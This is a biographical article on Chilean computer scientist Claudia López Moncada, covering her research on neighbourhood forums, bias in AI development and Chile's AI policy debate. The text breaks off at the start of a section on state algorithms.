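# Claudia López Moncada: career and research of a Chilean computer scientist

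## Education and doctoral research on online citizen forums, to 2016

Claudia Andrea López Moncada is a Chilean computer scientist who studies how people understand and use computer systems. Since about 2022, she has mainly studied how people deal with artificial intelligence. She joined the Universidad de Chile in Santiago in 2026. She is not the Colombian politician Claudia López Hernández, a former mayor of Bogotá.

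Her field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems that suit them. Her doctoral work belongs to social computing, which covers systems that people use to interact with one another, such as forums, Wikipedia and social media. Algorithmic transparency and algorithmic accountability matter for her later studies of algorithms in public services. Transparency means giving people usable information about an automated system: that it exists, what it does, who runs it and how it affects them. Accountability means making identifiable people or bodies answer for what the system does, with ways to contest and correct it.

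### Studies in Valparaíso and Pittsburgh

López trained at Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María (UTFSM), a Chilean university based in Valparaíso. ANID's *Claudia Andrea López Moncada*, a public profile from Chile's National Agency for Research and Development, lists a first degree in informatics engineering in 2004 and two more qualifications in 2006: the professional title of *ingeniera civil* in informatics, which does not refer to civil engineering, and a degree in informatics engineering science. UTFSM's *Claudia López*, a staff page, gives the latter as a master's.

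Her early papers were in software engineering. One is about how to display and compare the reasons behind a software system's architecture, and another is about Tutelkan, a framework that helps small organisations improve how they develop software. Between 2006 and 2010 she taught at the Universidad de Valparaíso and the Universidad Diego Portales, and worked part-time as a project engineer at UTFSM.

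In 2010 she won two scholarships for a doctorate abroad, one from the Fulbright Commission in Chile and one from Becas Chile, the state's programme. She used them to study at the School of Information Sciences at the University of Pittsburgh, where she also taught part-time in 2014. Her adviser was Rosta Farzan. She defended her dissertation on 24 November 2015; ANID dates her doctorate in information sciences and technology to 2016.

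### The question and the platform

Many neighbourhood websites attract enthusiasm at launch but later see little activity. Their audience is small by definition, and a neighbourhood produces only a few items of news a day. Most earlier studies were case studies of a single town, so it was hard to tell whether a site had failed because of its design or because of the place it served.

López came to this problem through smaller studies, which she summarised for a doctoral colloquium in *Investigating the Adoption of Local Online Communities* (López, 2014). With Brian Butler, she had compared 16 Facebook groups in four neighbourhoods and found that varied content helped groups survive. She had also followed 21 paper bulletin boards in five neighbourhoods. In a study of Yelp, a site for rating businesses, she had found that reviewers with local expertise wrote more useful reviews. She then planned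 to finish with a field experiment on live forums to test whether any of the patterns she found were causal. The finished dissertation does not include this experiment, and all its results are associations.

She studied E-Democracy.org, a non-profit platform that began in Minnesota in 1994 as an email list about election candidates. It later opened city-wide forums for political debate and, from the late 2000s, neighbourhood forums for everyday matters such as lost pets, garage sales and crime. A new forum needed 100 residents to sign up. Members gave their real names, a volunteer managed each forum, and a daily limit of two to six posts per member kept a few people from dominating the discussion. Since every forum ran on the same software under similar rules, differences between them were more likely to come from the neighbourhoods and their users.

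In *Modeling Sustainability of Participatory Information Systems for Urban Communities*, López (2015) divided the survival of a forum into three parts she could measure every quarter. Attraction covers people who join or post for the first time. Retention covers contributors from the previous quarter who post again. Performance is the volume of posts, in total and per contributor.

E-Democracy supplied the activity records of 35 neighbourhood and district forums in Minneapolis and St Paul, from the oldest forum's start in 2008 to mid-2014. The records contained 75,374 posts by 5,207 people. López matched them with public statistics on each area. She used principal component analysis, which groups variables that rise and fall together, to reduce 166 demographic variables to three: population size, diversity and residential instability. She then drew a network for each forum, linking users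 who had posted in the same thread, and calculated how closely knit the network was and how unequally its connections were spread.

### Why some forums did better

The neighbourhood-level analysis became a journal article, *Behind the myths of citizen participation* (López, Farzan and Lin, 2017). It related the state of a forum and its neighbourhood in one quarter of the year to attraction, retention and posting in the next, allowing for the forum's age and founding date. Yu-Ru Lin, the third author, had sat on the dissertation committee.

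The average forum had 53 contributors and 152 posts a quarter, or fewer than two posts a day, and kept about half of its contributors from one quarter to the next. Some forums had still run for six years, so the three authors doubted whether volume is the right measure of success for a local site.

The table gives some of their regression coefficients as percentages. Each figure is the difference associated with one extra percentage point of the factor on the left.

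| One percentage point more of | New members | Contributors retained | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who moved in since 2005 | −2.3% | −6.8% | −7.2% |
| Residents who are people of colour | no clear difference | +1.6% | +1.8% |
| Residents online both at home and at work (Minneapolis only) | +2.4% | +4.6% | +4.9% |
| Contributors who also post in other E-Democracy forums | +2.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |

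Residential turnover had the most consistent association with a weak forum. The share of recent arrivals ranged from 16% to 60% across the neighbourhoods, and each additional percentage point was associated with 7% fewer posts, so a ten-point increase would be associated with roughly half as many. The figure falls to about 5% per point once the model includes the forum's own recent activity and network. López and colleagues suggest that neighbours who have lived near each other for years have more social capital, meaning relationships they can draw on, and that a forum needs some of this to work, but they say their data cannot confirm the idea. The share of recent arrivals also represented a group of variables that included renting and household incomes under $35,000, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of moving house from that of being a tenant or being poor.

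The result on diversity surprised them, because research on volunteer associations usually finds that mixed groups lose members faster. One of their explanations is that the forums' users were less diverse than the neighbourhoods. The dissertation supports this with evidence that people of colour made up 43% of residents in the average neighbourhood but only about 8% of those who answered a user survey. If this explanation is right, the result is weak evidence of how well diverse groups get on in a forum.

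Population size mattered less than designers tend to assume. Forums in larger neighbourhoods attracted more new people, though not in every version of the model, and there was little sign that they kept more contributors or produced more posts. The more active forums served areas of about 11,000 people on average, so designers need not rule out a local site because its catchment area is small.

Forums also did better with a mix of newcomers and long-standing contributors. This mix was measured by the coefficient of variation of tenure, which is the standard deviation of the time since each contributor's first post, divided by the mean. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with about 37% more new members in the following quarter, but only about 3% more posts. Closely knit networks were associated with fewer new members and posts, perhaps because they seemed closed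 to outsiders. The authors call the influence of network structure "somewhat dubious", and their network links record shared threads, not friendships.

All 35 forums were still active when López collected the data, so the study can show how livelier forums differ from quieter ones, but not directly why some forums survive and others close. It covers only one US state and did not measure how civic-minded each neighbourhood was to begin with.

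### Calls to action, replies and newcomers

For the dissertation, three annotators read 516 thread-opening posts and marked whether each asked readers to do something. The coding scheme came from earlier research on Facebook, which treats such "mobilisation" requests as attempts to draw on social capital. About 83% of the posts made such a request. Nearly half of the sample consisted of invitations, offers and attempts to coordinate, and a fifth asked for favours or collective action, such as finding a lost dog. In *Lend me sugar, I am your neighbor!*, López and Farzan (2015) had similarly concluded from 22 forums that residents used them mainly to mobilise one another's resources.

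López then trained a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, to sort 32,362 opening posts. It was correct about 70% of the time. It recognised 86% of the invitations and offers but only half of the posts that made no request, so the results for invitations are the most reliable. Forums with a larger share of invitations and offers had more posts in the next quarter but kept fewer of their contributors. Questions and requests for advice were associated with more contributors staying. López interprets this to mean that a forum full of event notices becomes a noticeboard, where people post announcements but don't talk to each other. She, Farzan and Lin returned to the subject in a 2017 conference paper, *Engaging neighbors*, and called mobilisation messaging a "double-edged sword" in its subtitle.

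The data on individual users are consistent with this. Posts that made an invitation or offer had about half the odds of getting a reply that posts with no request had. Only 35% of new threads received a reply, but about 80% of the people who started them posted again within three months. Those whose previous post had received a reply had 2.3 times the odds of posting again, and the difference was largest for newcomers. Newcomers were more likely than experienced users to get a reply, the reverse of what earlier studies of other online groups had found, but they were less likely to stay. This helps explain why a mix of the two works, because newcomers start conversations and experienced users are more likely to still be there the following quarter.

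### What the logs could not show

The activity records do not show what people did outside the forum, so López used a survey that E-Democracy had designed and run for a week in December 2014, with 1,373 responses. About 42% of respondents had followed up on a forum topic by private email, by telephone or in person. These people were more likely to be satisfied with the forum as a place to exchange views and to get involved in the community, whether or not they also posted publicly.

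The survey is weaker evidence of what the forums achieved. E-Democracy advertised it on its own platform, so it probably reached the keenest users, and it covered most topics with a single question. Although 72% of respondents were satisfied with the opportunities to engage with their community, only 17% said that the forum had led them to meet more neighbours, and 8% that it had led them to volunteer more. With Di Lu as lead author, Farzan and López later studied what influences newcomers to take part offline in communities that combine online contact with meetings in person (*To Go or Not to Go!*, Lu, Farzan and Lopez, 2017).

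In the last of her three dissertation studies, López examined whether E-Democracy's own choices had brought in women and people of colour, whom it had struggled to attract to its early forums. She interviewed the founder and senior staff and read the organisation's blog to identify the choices that mattered. The forums did not record users' gender or race, so she then estimated both from their names, using several methods.

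- Neighbourhood forums had a larger share of women and people of colour than the city-wide political forums, among both users and posts. Even so, women across the platform wrote about half as many posts each as men.
- Outreach in person, at festivals and on doorsteps, seemed at first to bring in more people of colour. Most of that effect lost statistical significance once López allowed for who lived in each neighbourhood, and what remained depended on how she had estimated race. She calls the evidence encouraging but inconclusive.
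- A limit of two or three posts a day made no detectable difference compared with a limit of four to six. No forum went without a limit, so the study cannot say whether having one helps.

The outreach result is a good argument for her method. Without the neighbourhood statistics, E-Democracy could have credited its campaign with a difference that was due in large part to the neighbourhoods where it had campaigned.

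López has kept the same approach, writing in her ANID profile that she has since combined quantitative and qualitative methods to study system design and people's involvement in technological platforms. Her research on AI starts from the same concern with how citizens understand a system and what its design allows them to do.

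## Academic posts and the move into AI research, 2015 to 2026

López began teaching full-time at UTFSM in 2015, the year she defended her dissertation, and worked there for about ten years before moving to the Universidad de Chile. During that time she joined two AI research centres.

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | Instructor | UTFSM |
| 2017–2025 | Assistant professor | UTFSM |
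| 2022 | Associate researcher | CENIA |
| 2022–2025 | Principal investigator | FAIR |
| From 2024 | Principal researcher | CENIA |
| 2025–2026 | Associate professor | UTFSM |
| From 2026 | Faculty member | Universidad de Chile |

The dates come from ANID, except for her first post at CENIA, which appears only in the centre's own report. By López's count, seven graduate and 38 undergraduate students completed their degrees under her supervision at UTFSM.

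Some web pages still list her at UTFSM. She was on the university's staff page in August 2026, and in June an English version of her ANID record still gave her rank as assistant professor, which she stopped being in 2025. The evidence for the move is more recent and more specific. In March 2026 she signed *La Inteligencia Artificial como Dimensión Estratégica de la Universidad de Chile* (2026), an open letter from Comunidad Académica Interdisciplinaria to the candidates for rector of the Universidad de Chile. She signed as an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science and the Data and Artificial Intelligence Initiative, and the university hosts the letter on its site. Journalists have since introduced her as an academic there, including the broadcaster TVN in August and Radio Cooperativa in September.

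Neither ANID nor UTFSM lists a post for her at the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data, another Chilean research centre, and writing papers with its researchers would not make her a member.

### From social media to recommendations

Her early research at UTFSM stayed close to her doctoral work. In one project, she examined whether the social media strategies of non-profit organisations affected citizen participation in cities. With Li and Farzan, she studied how Wikipedia's language communities work together to cover events around the world. She also worked with Vargas, Buil-Aranda and Hogan on an interface for exploring knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things.

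In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. González, Yu, Figueroa, López and Aragon compared the response on social media across languages in *Global reactions to the Cambridge Analytica scandal* (2019). Facebook had users all over the world, so a study in English alone would have left out many of the people affected. Four of the team returned to the scandal in a 2022 journal article on how concerns about information privacy differed between regions. López's later studies of algorithms in public services address a similar problem, since they examine what people think of a system that uses their data and whose workings they cannot see.

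She then led an ANID-funded project on recommendations in online markets, with Santander and Codocedo as co-investigators. UTFSM lists its title as "Serendipity for equitable recommendations in digital markets", with an application to cooperation among women who ran micro-businesses during the pandemic.

A recommender system chooses which products or sellers to show each user. If it relies on past popularity, well-known sellers get most of the attention and become even better known, while few users see a new one-person business. In this field, serendipity means that a recommendation is useful but unexpected, so designing for it is one way to help users find less visible businesses. A 2024 version of López's ANID record describes an AI project for and with associations of women entrepreneurs, which fits her training in designing systems around their users. None of the publications in her current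 record has micro-businesses in its title, though, so the project is better evidence of the direction of her interests than of whether such recommendations help.

ANID also lists her on Feminist.AI, a project to promote feminist and community-driven AI research in Latin America.

### Human-centred AI at CENIA and FAIR

CENIA, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, has four founding universities: the Universidad Católica, the Universidad de Chile, UTFSM and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. López has worked for two of them. ANID provides CENIA's core funding and receives its quarterly financial reports. The centre began within the Universidad Católica and became an independent non-profit corporation in 2023.

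CENIA does research, trains people and builds AI systems for companies and public bodies. Its *Memoria Año 2024* (2025) records 15 contracts with industry that year. Technology work brought in about $644,000, which the centre puts at 27% of its total income, up from 2% in its first year.

López joined CENIA as an associate researcher in human-centred AI, one of its five research lines, which starts from the needs, understanding and rights of the people who use AI or are affected by it. CENIA's *Memoria Año 2022 Gestión de Investigación, Administrativa y Asuntos Económicos* (2023) lists her under the line's two principal researchers, Marcelo Mendoza and Bárbara Poblete. CENIA's *Memoria Año 2023 Gestión de Investigación, Administración y Asuntos Económicos* (2024) lists her as a principal researcher in Poblete's place, alongside Mendoza, a computer scientist at the Universidad Católica. ANID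 dates her new role from 2024. The two records may not conflict, because CENIA prepared its report on 2023 in March 2024 and could have listed the researchers in post that month.

Principal researchers lead their research line and help evaluate the centre's other researchers each year. According to CENIA's web page *Líneas de Investigación*, the line that López and Mendoza share aims to develop technology for a fair, safe and transparent use of AI, ways to assess AI's effect on society, and tools that make its results easier to interpret and explain. In 2022 the line's plans included a public repository of algorithmic systems in Chile that use AI, and a dashboard of those that the state runs. A public register is a first step in algorithmic transparency, because people cannot ask about a system if they do not know it exists. López's later research is about the next step, deciding what to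 tell people about these systems.

As part of CENIA, the research line is close to people who build AI. López studies how developers can deal with ethical problems in their work. CENIA, where she and Mendoza study the social effects of AI, also earns part of its income by selling AI.

FAIR had the narrower purpose of studying the futures of AI and its social and cultural implications in Chile and Latin America. It was a Millennium Nucleus, a research centre with ANID funding for a limited period. Martín Tironi, of the Universidad Católica's faculty of architecture, design and urban studies, directed it. López was a principal investigator from 2022 until the centre closed in 2025. FAIR funded her studies of how citizens understand algorithms in public services.

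### How her subject changed

In her ANID profile, López writes that her work "previously" centred on social technologies and their implications for citizens. She now studies how citizens understand and interact with AI, and how developers can build ethical considerations into their work. She doesn't say why she changed subject, and the only date she gives for the newer work is 2022, when FAIR started.

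Her publications suggest that the change was gradual. UTFSM's selection includes the Wikipedia article and another on students' computational thinking from 2023, while its first article on people's experience of algorithms in public services dates from 2024. Research takes time to reach a journal, so her projects are a better guide than her papers to when she changed direction. Judging by the dates, the two centres' funding and colleagues probably helped, since she had joined both by 2022.

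Descriptions of her specialisms have also changed. The UTFSM staff page lists social computing, user-centred design, participatory technologies and a sociotechnical approach to information systems (one that considers a technology together with the people and institutions around it). It does not list AI. By 2024 her ANID record listed human-centred AI first, ahead of social computing and user experience. The current version still begins with human-centred AI and social computing, but human-computer interaction and responsible AI have replaced user experience and user-centred design.

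Journalists now ask her about AI companies. In a September 2026 radio interview, Cooperativa's *Académica ve oportunidad para instalar control externo a las grandes corporaciones* (2026), she said that academics cannot independently assess the risks of the leading companies' models, and that the only evidence comes from the companies and their former employees. She argued for evaluations by trusted third parties, which could give society grounds to prohibit a dangerous line of development.

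### The user experience laboratory

At UTFSM, López helped set up and co-directed LabUX, a laboratory for testing how people use software. The lab came out of a partnership between the university and Scotiabank to improve the training of informatics students. The partnership covered AI, cybersecurity and human-centred software development, and López co-led the last of these.

The first laboratory opened in Valparaíso, and the partners later built another in Santiago. Staff and students record people using a system and analyse what they do, which can show where a design confuses users. In her ANID profile, López calls the laboratory an ambitious attempt at closer collaboration between a university and a Chilean company. She plans to keep working with it on human-centred design and evaluating AI.

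### DashAI

DashAI is a free program that lets people train and compare AI models without writing code. Felipe Bravo of the Universidad de Chile leads the project, and López is co-lead. DashAI uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a person has written. For instance, a clinic could use a spreadsheet of past appointments to train a model that predicts which patients will miss their next one.

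This usually requires a programming language such as Python. In DashAI the user works through the same steps on a visual interface:

- explore the data and clean up errors
- train one or more models on it
- compare their results
- look at explanations of how a model reached its answers

The program runs on the user's computer, whereas many commercial tools send data to a company's servers. TVN's *Entrevista* (2026) describes this as an advantage in fields such as health and law, where records are often confidential. López also presents it as a matter of technological sovereignty, because people and organisations keep full control of their information. The disadvantage is that the user's computer must do all the computing.

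DashAI predates López's formal role in it. CENIA was already working on the project in 2022, in its vision and language research line, which included Bravo but not López. A Universidad de Chile thesis on the program's interface, *Diseño e implementación de interfaz de usuario para software de inteligencia artificial* (2023), places it within OpenCENIA, an open-source initiative. López is listed as alternate director of the grant that now supports it, which runs from 2025 to 2027 according to ANID's *Dashai* (2025). The Universidad de Chile officially presented the program in August 2026 through its Data and Artificial Intelligence Initiative, and López was among those who explained it to the press.

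By then people had downloaded DashAI more than 20,000 times, Vega (2026) reported in *DashAI* for the newspaper La Tercera. Vega wrote that the project is meant to help small and medium-sized businesses manage their data. The downloads show interest, but not how many people still use the program or whether those without technical training can build a reliable model with it. DashAI removes the need to program, but its users still have to judge whether their data are good enough and whether a model's errors matter. Watching people use it, as LabUX does with other software, would be one way to find out how well they manage.

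### Women in computing and a new study of teenagers

López sits on the steering committee of Chile's Women in Computing event. Her publications include a conference paper on women who leave UTFSM's informatics degree in their first year. With González, Vásquez and Castro, she wrote the 2023 article on inequalities in computational thinking among students entering a Chilean university of science and technology. Computational thinking is the ability to set out a problem so that a computer can solve it. In 2024 she was one of two co-investigators on a UTFSM project, led by Vásquez, to support women through their science studies.

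Two of the newest projects in her ANID record concern how people deal with AI. One is a grant on algorithmic literacy, which continues her research on the state's algorithms. The other is a study of how using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, affects high-school students' thinking. Any effect will be hard to establish, because teenagers who rely heavily on a chatbot may already differ from those who don't. López faced a similar difficulty in her dissertation on neighbourhood forums.

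## Bias in AI development and Chile's debate on AI, 2022 to 2026

López's work on bias in AI developed from a project for Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific economies that includes Chile. A biased system makes systematic errors that can put some groups at a disadvantage. In 2023 APEC published *Best Practices to Detect and Avoid Harmful Biases in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report on biases that workshop participants had identified. López co-authored a related comparative study, for which CENIA researchers reviewed the literature on biases and ways to reduce them.

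The workshop used a diagram from the comparative study that shows the stages of an AI project, known together as a pipeline. The stages run from defining the problem, through collecting and labelling data and building the model, to using the model and interpreting its results. López and Gabriela Arriagada Bruneau, a philosopher at CENIA, based the diagram on the versions most common in earlier research.

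Arriagada Bruneau was also writing a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, in which she proposed the Bias Network Approach (BNA), a guided discussion where AI developers map how biases and their causes are connected across a project. In *The Bias Network Approach*, Arriagada Bruneau (2024) credits López with the idea of using the APEC pipeline to test the method. López also helped design the pilot and did a substantial part of the writing and editing of the article about it.

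### The Bias Network Approach

Researchers usually sort biases into three kinds. Societal biases come from history and institutions, technical biases from data and statistics, and cognitive biases from errors of human judgement. Arriagada-Bruneau, López and Davidoff (2025), in *A Bias Network Approach (BNA) to Encourage Ethical Reflection Among AI Developers*, found that earlier work links most biases and their remedies to one or a few stages of a project. For example, if a data set has too few examples from one group of people, developers can add more, but this does not address bias in decisions they make later.

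Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues call treating each bias separately the "isolationist approach". Their first objection is that developers who do this can lose sight of the setting in which people will use the system. These developers also face a long list of unconnected problems, which can overwhelm a small team with no training in ethics. A bias that they correct at one stage may return at another because its cause is still there.

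The BNA starts from the causes of bias. Besides the developers, it needs a team of "prompters" who ask the questions. At least one prompter should have technical training in AI, and others should come from philosophy, ethics or the social sciences.

1. The developers describe their project, its data and their own backgrounds. The prompters study the project and prepare open questions.
2. In the session, the prompters go through the pipeline and ask how the developers made their decisions. They show the team common biases from the literature and ask whether it considered them, but they do not prescribe solutions.
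3. The discussion links biases to their sources. A source can be a decision, by the team or by an outside body such as a ministry, or a material limit such as missing data or too few staff.
4. A map shows these links and where they lead. It separates effects on the model before deployment from effects on the wider system once people use it, and direct links from indirect ones.
5. The developers discuss the map with the prompters, record the reasons for their choices and decide what to change.

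The pilot took about eight hours of each prompter's time and about three hours of the developers'.

### The hospital waiting-list pilot

The pilot concerned a model that processes referrals to Chile's public hospitals. The state guarantees specialist appointments within a fixed time for some conditions, and patients with other conditions join a general waiting list. In 2017 more than 1.5 million people were on the list, and the average wait was over 400 days. The model picks out seven kinds of information from each referral, such as diseases, body parts and medicines, so that officials can see which conditions have the most patients waiting. It scored about 80 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls when a model applies wrong labels or misses right ones. The health ministry had not put it into use.

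The three authors, an ethicist, an informatics engineer (López) and a sociologist, interviewed three of the model's developers for two hours. The interviewees were a researcher in applied mathematics and health AI, a computer science engineer and a dentist with expertise in medical informatics. Two of them joined a 90-minute follow-up. The authors drew 46 codes (labels for biases and related factors) from the transcripts and grouped them into seven themes.

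The developers' choice of training examples illustrates how causes combine. They had obtained 5,157,902 referrals, of which 12% were dental. People have to label some of these texts by hand before a model can learn from them, and the team labelled 5,000. Of those, 2,067 (about 41%) were dental, compared with about 600 in a proportional sample.

The team was short of data. It began without an agreement with the ministry, and the pandemic then blocked other ways of getting records. It asked 29 health services for records under Chile's transparency law, and 23 agreed. Because the law allowed services to refuse requests that would take too much time, the developers accepted whatever they received. Some services had well-organised digital records, while some centres also kept manual ones.

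The developers then used only diagnoses of more than 100 characters, which left 107,235 of 994,946 distinct entries. Short entries were more common in dentistry, so this threshold alone would have reduced the number of dental cases and cannot explain their surplus. It probably made the remaining dental cases less typical, because the model was trained on long dental notes but would receive many short ones in practice.

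The surplus arose because the team chose to balance medical and dental data and wanted to use the expertise of a dentist, one of its few members. One developer said that "we did not make any conscious decisions about it" and that the team had thought of this as data sampling, separate from building the model.

A skewed sample affects what a model learns and can misrepresent how well it works. Suppose a model labelled 90% of dental referrals correctly but only 75% of medical ones. It would score 81% on a sample that was 41% dental, but 77% on the real list. Developers sometimes over-represent a small group on purpose to help a model learn about rare cases, which can be a good decision. This team began to consider the consequences only when the prompters asked about them.

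Other sources of bias predated the project. One developer pointed out that municipalities fund primary care, so richer ones can afford better systems for managing data. A model trained on their records could reflect inequality between municipalities even if the developers handled the data correctly.

The developers also found a bias in their own professional training. They came mostly from engineering and had tried to get the best F1 score without asking how a better score would help anyone. They had thought little about who in the ministry would use the model and had not planned a way for users to report errors. Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues call this "professional bias" and argue that it does not fit the usual three kinds of bias, because people acquire it by learning to do their job well.

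The developers liked having outsiders question them, and one suggested publishing a map alongside a research paper so that readers could see the choices behind the results. The method was meant to spare developers from overload, and the map made the biases easier to follow, but another developer found their growing number "pretty overwhelming".

The pilot is early evidence, and its authors do not expect its findings to apply to every team. It involved one small group that already had concerns about ethics. The model was finished, so the pilot could not test whether the BNA leads developers to build a better one, and any effects after deployment were predictions. The authors ran the sessions they assessed, so the developers may have been reluctant to criticise the method in front of them. The pilot did not compare the group with a similar team using a checklist, so the benefit may have come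 from talking to outsiders for two hours rather than from the network. The authors planned further case studies with other teams and projects.

### How Congress debated AI

The BNA encourages developers to question what they had taken for granted. López also worked on a study, led by Mónica Humeres, of the opposite process in politics, in which possible disagreements disappear from a debate. In *Cooling down AI regulation controversies*, Humeres, Cotoras and colleagues (2025) followed 51 sessions on AI in Chile's Chamber of Deputies and Senate during 2023 and 2024 to learn why public disputes about AI tend to fade quickly although its risks are well documented. They identified three ways this happened in Congress.

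- Participants deflected liability by describing AI as a finished and neutral tool, neither good nor bad. This draws attention away from the people who design a system or decide to use it.
- Legislators used technology policy to serve immediate political concerns, such as public safety. Environmental damage, effects on the regions and Chile's dependence on foreign technology received less attention.
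- Participants turned regulation into a question of morals, offering ethical principles in place of rules set by the state. Industry representatives were the main supporters of this approach, which the researchers regard as self-regulation that favours companies.

A simpler explanation, which some of the study's findings support, is that the participants agreed with each other. Humeres and colleagues report that participants had fairly similar views, that many of the technical experts also had affiliations that brought in corporate interests, and that experts from outside computer science had less influence. A group like this might have little to argue about, so nobody would need to defuse disputes.

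The two explanations differ in what happened to objections. If someone raised the environmental impact of data centres and the discussion moved on to crime, the debate cooled down, but if nobody raised it, the choice of speakers is the more likely cause. The study describes contentious discussions that cooled down, so agreement cannot be the whole explanation. It also found constructive exchanges in some circumstances, which suggests that the cooling was not inevitable. For topics that hardly came up, it is difficult to tell whether the cause was what speakers did or who was chosen to speak. The researchers recommend a better balance of disciplines and a wider range of views, which would help in either case.

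The idea of cooling down also depends on a judgement about which subjects deserved more argument. The researchers think technological sovereignty and the environment did. A legislator who thought crime was more urgent could accept their description of the debate and still think the debate was well run.

### The state of the AI bill

Chile's main AI bill has since become openly disputed. It combines a 2023 proposal with one from President Gabriel Boric's government, which reached the Chamber on 7 May 2024, according to Silva Ordóñez's *Bill regulating artificial intelligence introduced to Congress*. The Chamber approved the combined text and sent it to the Senate. According to CADE Project's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, deputies added a duty to label AI-generated or AI-altered content and gave a larger role to the Consejo para la Transparencia (CPLT),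 the public body that oversees access to government information.

The bill follows the European Union's AI law in basing obligations on risk:

| Level of risk | Treatment or meaning |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Banned, for example social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, live biometric recognition in public places |
| High | Could harm people's rights through misuse or poor design, and subject to audits |
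| Limited | Small risk of manipulation or error |
| No evident risk | All other uses |

Systems used in education, employment, health and public order would face stricter limits, so a model like the one in the BNA pilot could be subject to them if the ministry used it.

The government of José Antonio Kast, which succeeded Boric's in 2026, announced in August that it would replace the entire text of Chile's AI bill. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the existing bill incongruous and too close to a European model of prevention and prohibition, and the government looked instead to the United States and Singapore, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) reported that experts saw the challenge as cutting bureaucracy while still protecting people's rights. By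 October, Lincolao was preparing a version without risk categories and called the choice between innovation and safety a false one, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026).

The Senate's committee on science and the future waited for this version, but the government did not submit it. In early November 2026 the committee voted unanimously to approve the idea of legislating, which sent the bill to the full Senate. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* reported a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments, including the government's. The government wanted to remove the bill's central feature, the levels of risk.

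A separate bill on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, would recognise a "right to digital integrity". The Chamber approved it in general in July with 128 votes in favour, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

The dispute over the main bill is only limited evidence that Congress had cooled down a real controversy. It shows that people in Chilean politics disagree about how to regulate AI. But a new government started the dispute, and it is about how strict the law should be, not the environmental and regional questions that Humeres and her co-authors found missing.

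### AI in the news and in public funding

López and her colleagues studied how Chileans talk about AI in several settings, including Congress. *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chilean news coverage of AI moved from industry hype toward criticism. López was one of its six authors.

She was the lead author of a study of public money. López, Luco and colleagues (2025), in *Performing Productivity*, analysed the descriptions of 205 AI projects that Chile's main public agencies had funded over a decade, in research, business and creative work. They identified five narratives about what AI is for:

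- raising productivity
- transforming society
- a subject that people need to learn about
- "smart" surveillance
- creative inquiry rooted in a particular place

Productivity was the dominant story throughout the decade. López and colleagues argue that it suits both sides, since it lets applicants present their interests as those of long-established institutions. Project descriptions are written partly to win support, so they are better evidence of what applicants expect an agency to value than of what the applicants later did. This is less of a weakness in a study of how the state's expectations shape AI development, since applicants will probably emphasize productivity more if an agency rewards it.

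### Positions she has written or signed

López has also put her name to texts that recommend what people should do about AI. In 2023 she was first author of *¿Cómo navegar el camino hacia la ética en IA?*, an essay written with Davidoff and Arriagada Bruneau and published in *Bits de Ciencia*, the magazine of the Universidad de Chile's computer science department. The essay begins with a gap in how universities supervise research. Ethics committees protect the people who take part in a study, but the harm from AI often comes after the study has ended, when an organisation starts to use the system. The system might wrongly deny someone a state benefit, for example, and leave them with no way to appeal.

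The essay describes how CENIA tried to fill this gap. In late 2022 its researchers held interviews and focus groups with the centre's members, and found little formal knowledge of AI ethics and some negative views of it. A working group then chose principles for the centre. Sustainability, human rights and human control of AI apply to everything. The others come under professional responsibility, because people make the decisions at every stage of a project. Transparency is especially important among these, because people cannot challenge unfair treatment or hold anyone responsible if they do not know how a system works.

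The working group turned these principles into questions that depend on the project, such as whether it uses personal data or involves labelling, and began a pilot in the second half of 2023. López Moncada and colleagues do not think every project must address every principle. They want researchers to treat ethics as a way of improving AI and not only as a restriction. They also call for approaches specific to Latin America, where there is much less evidence of AI's effects.

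The essay presents CENIA's work as support for legislation in the region and warns of "ethics washing", in which companies adopt principles to improve their image. CENIA's work is compatible with the legislative study's criticism of using ethical principles in place of law, because a research centre can adopt its own principles without claiming that they make regulation unnecessary.

The same approach appears in *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence and Information Technologies* (Arriagada Bruneau, López and Mendoza, 2025), a textbook for advanced students. CRC Press, part of Taylor and Francis, published it with a 2026 copyright date. Its 226 pages first cover ways to build ethics into AI projects, feminism, sustainability and changes in work, then fairness, accountability and transparency in recommender systems, methods for reducing bias in language models, and disinformation.

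In March 2026, López signed an open letter from the Comunidad Académica Interdisciplinaria, Universidad de Chile, to the university's candidates for rector. The 50 signatories, who also include Humeres and Felipe Bravo of DashAI, said that AI was almost absent from the campaign and asked the candidates to discuss eight subjects. These included the university's dependence on private platforms, unequal access to AI, its environmental impact and its effect on young people's ability to think, which the letter treats as urgent. The letter says that its signatories range from optimists to critics, so López's signature shows that she wanted the debate, but not where she stands on each subject.

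Her own view of AI risk is clearer in her September 2026 radio interview, where she called for outside evaluations. This goes further than the 2023 essay, which was mainly about what researchers could do voluntarily. Outside evaluations also address a problem with the BNA, which depends on developers being willing to answer questions. An outside evaluator would be most useful when a company is unwilling to answer them.

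## What citizens want to know about the state's algorithms, 2024 to 2026

Chilean public bodies use software to help decide who gets a school place, a pension or paid sick leave. In two studies funded by FAIR, López and her colleagues asked people how they understand public services that use such software and what the state should tell them.

### What the state uses and what it discloses

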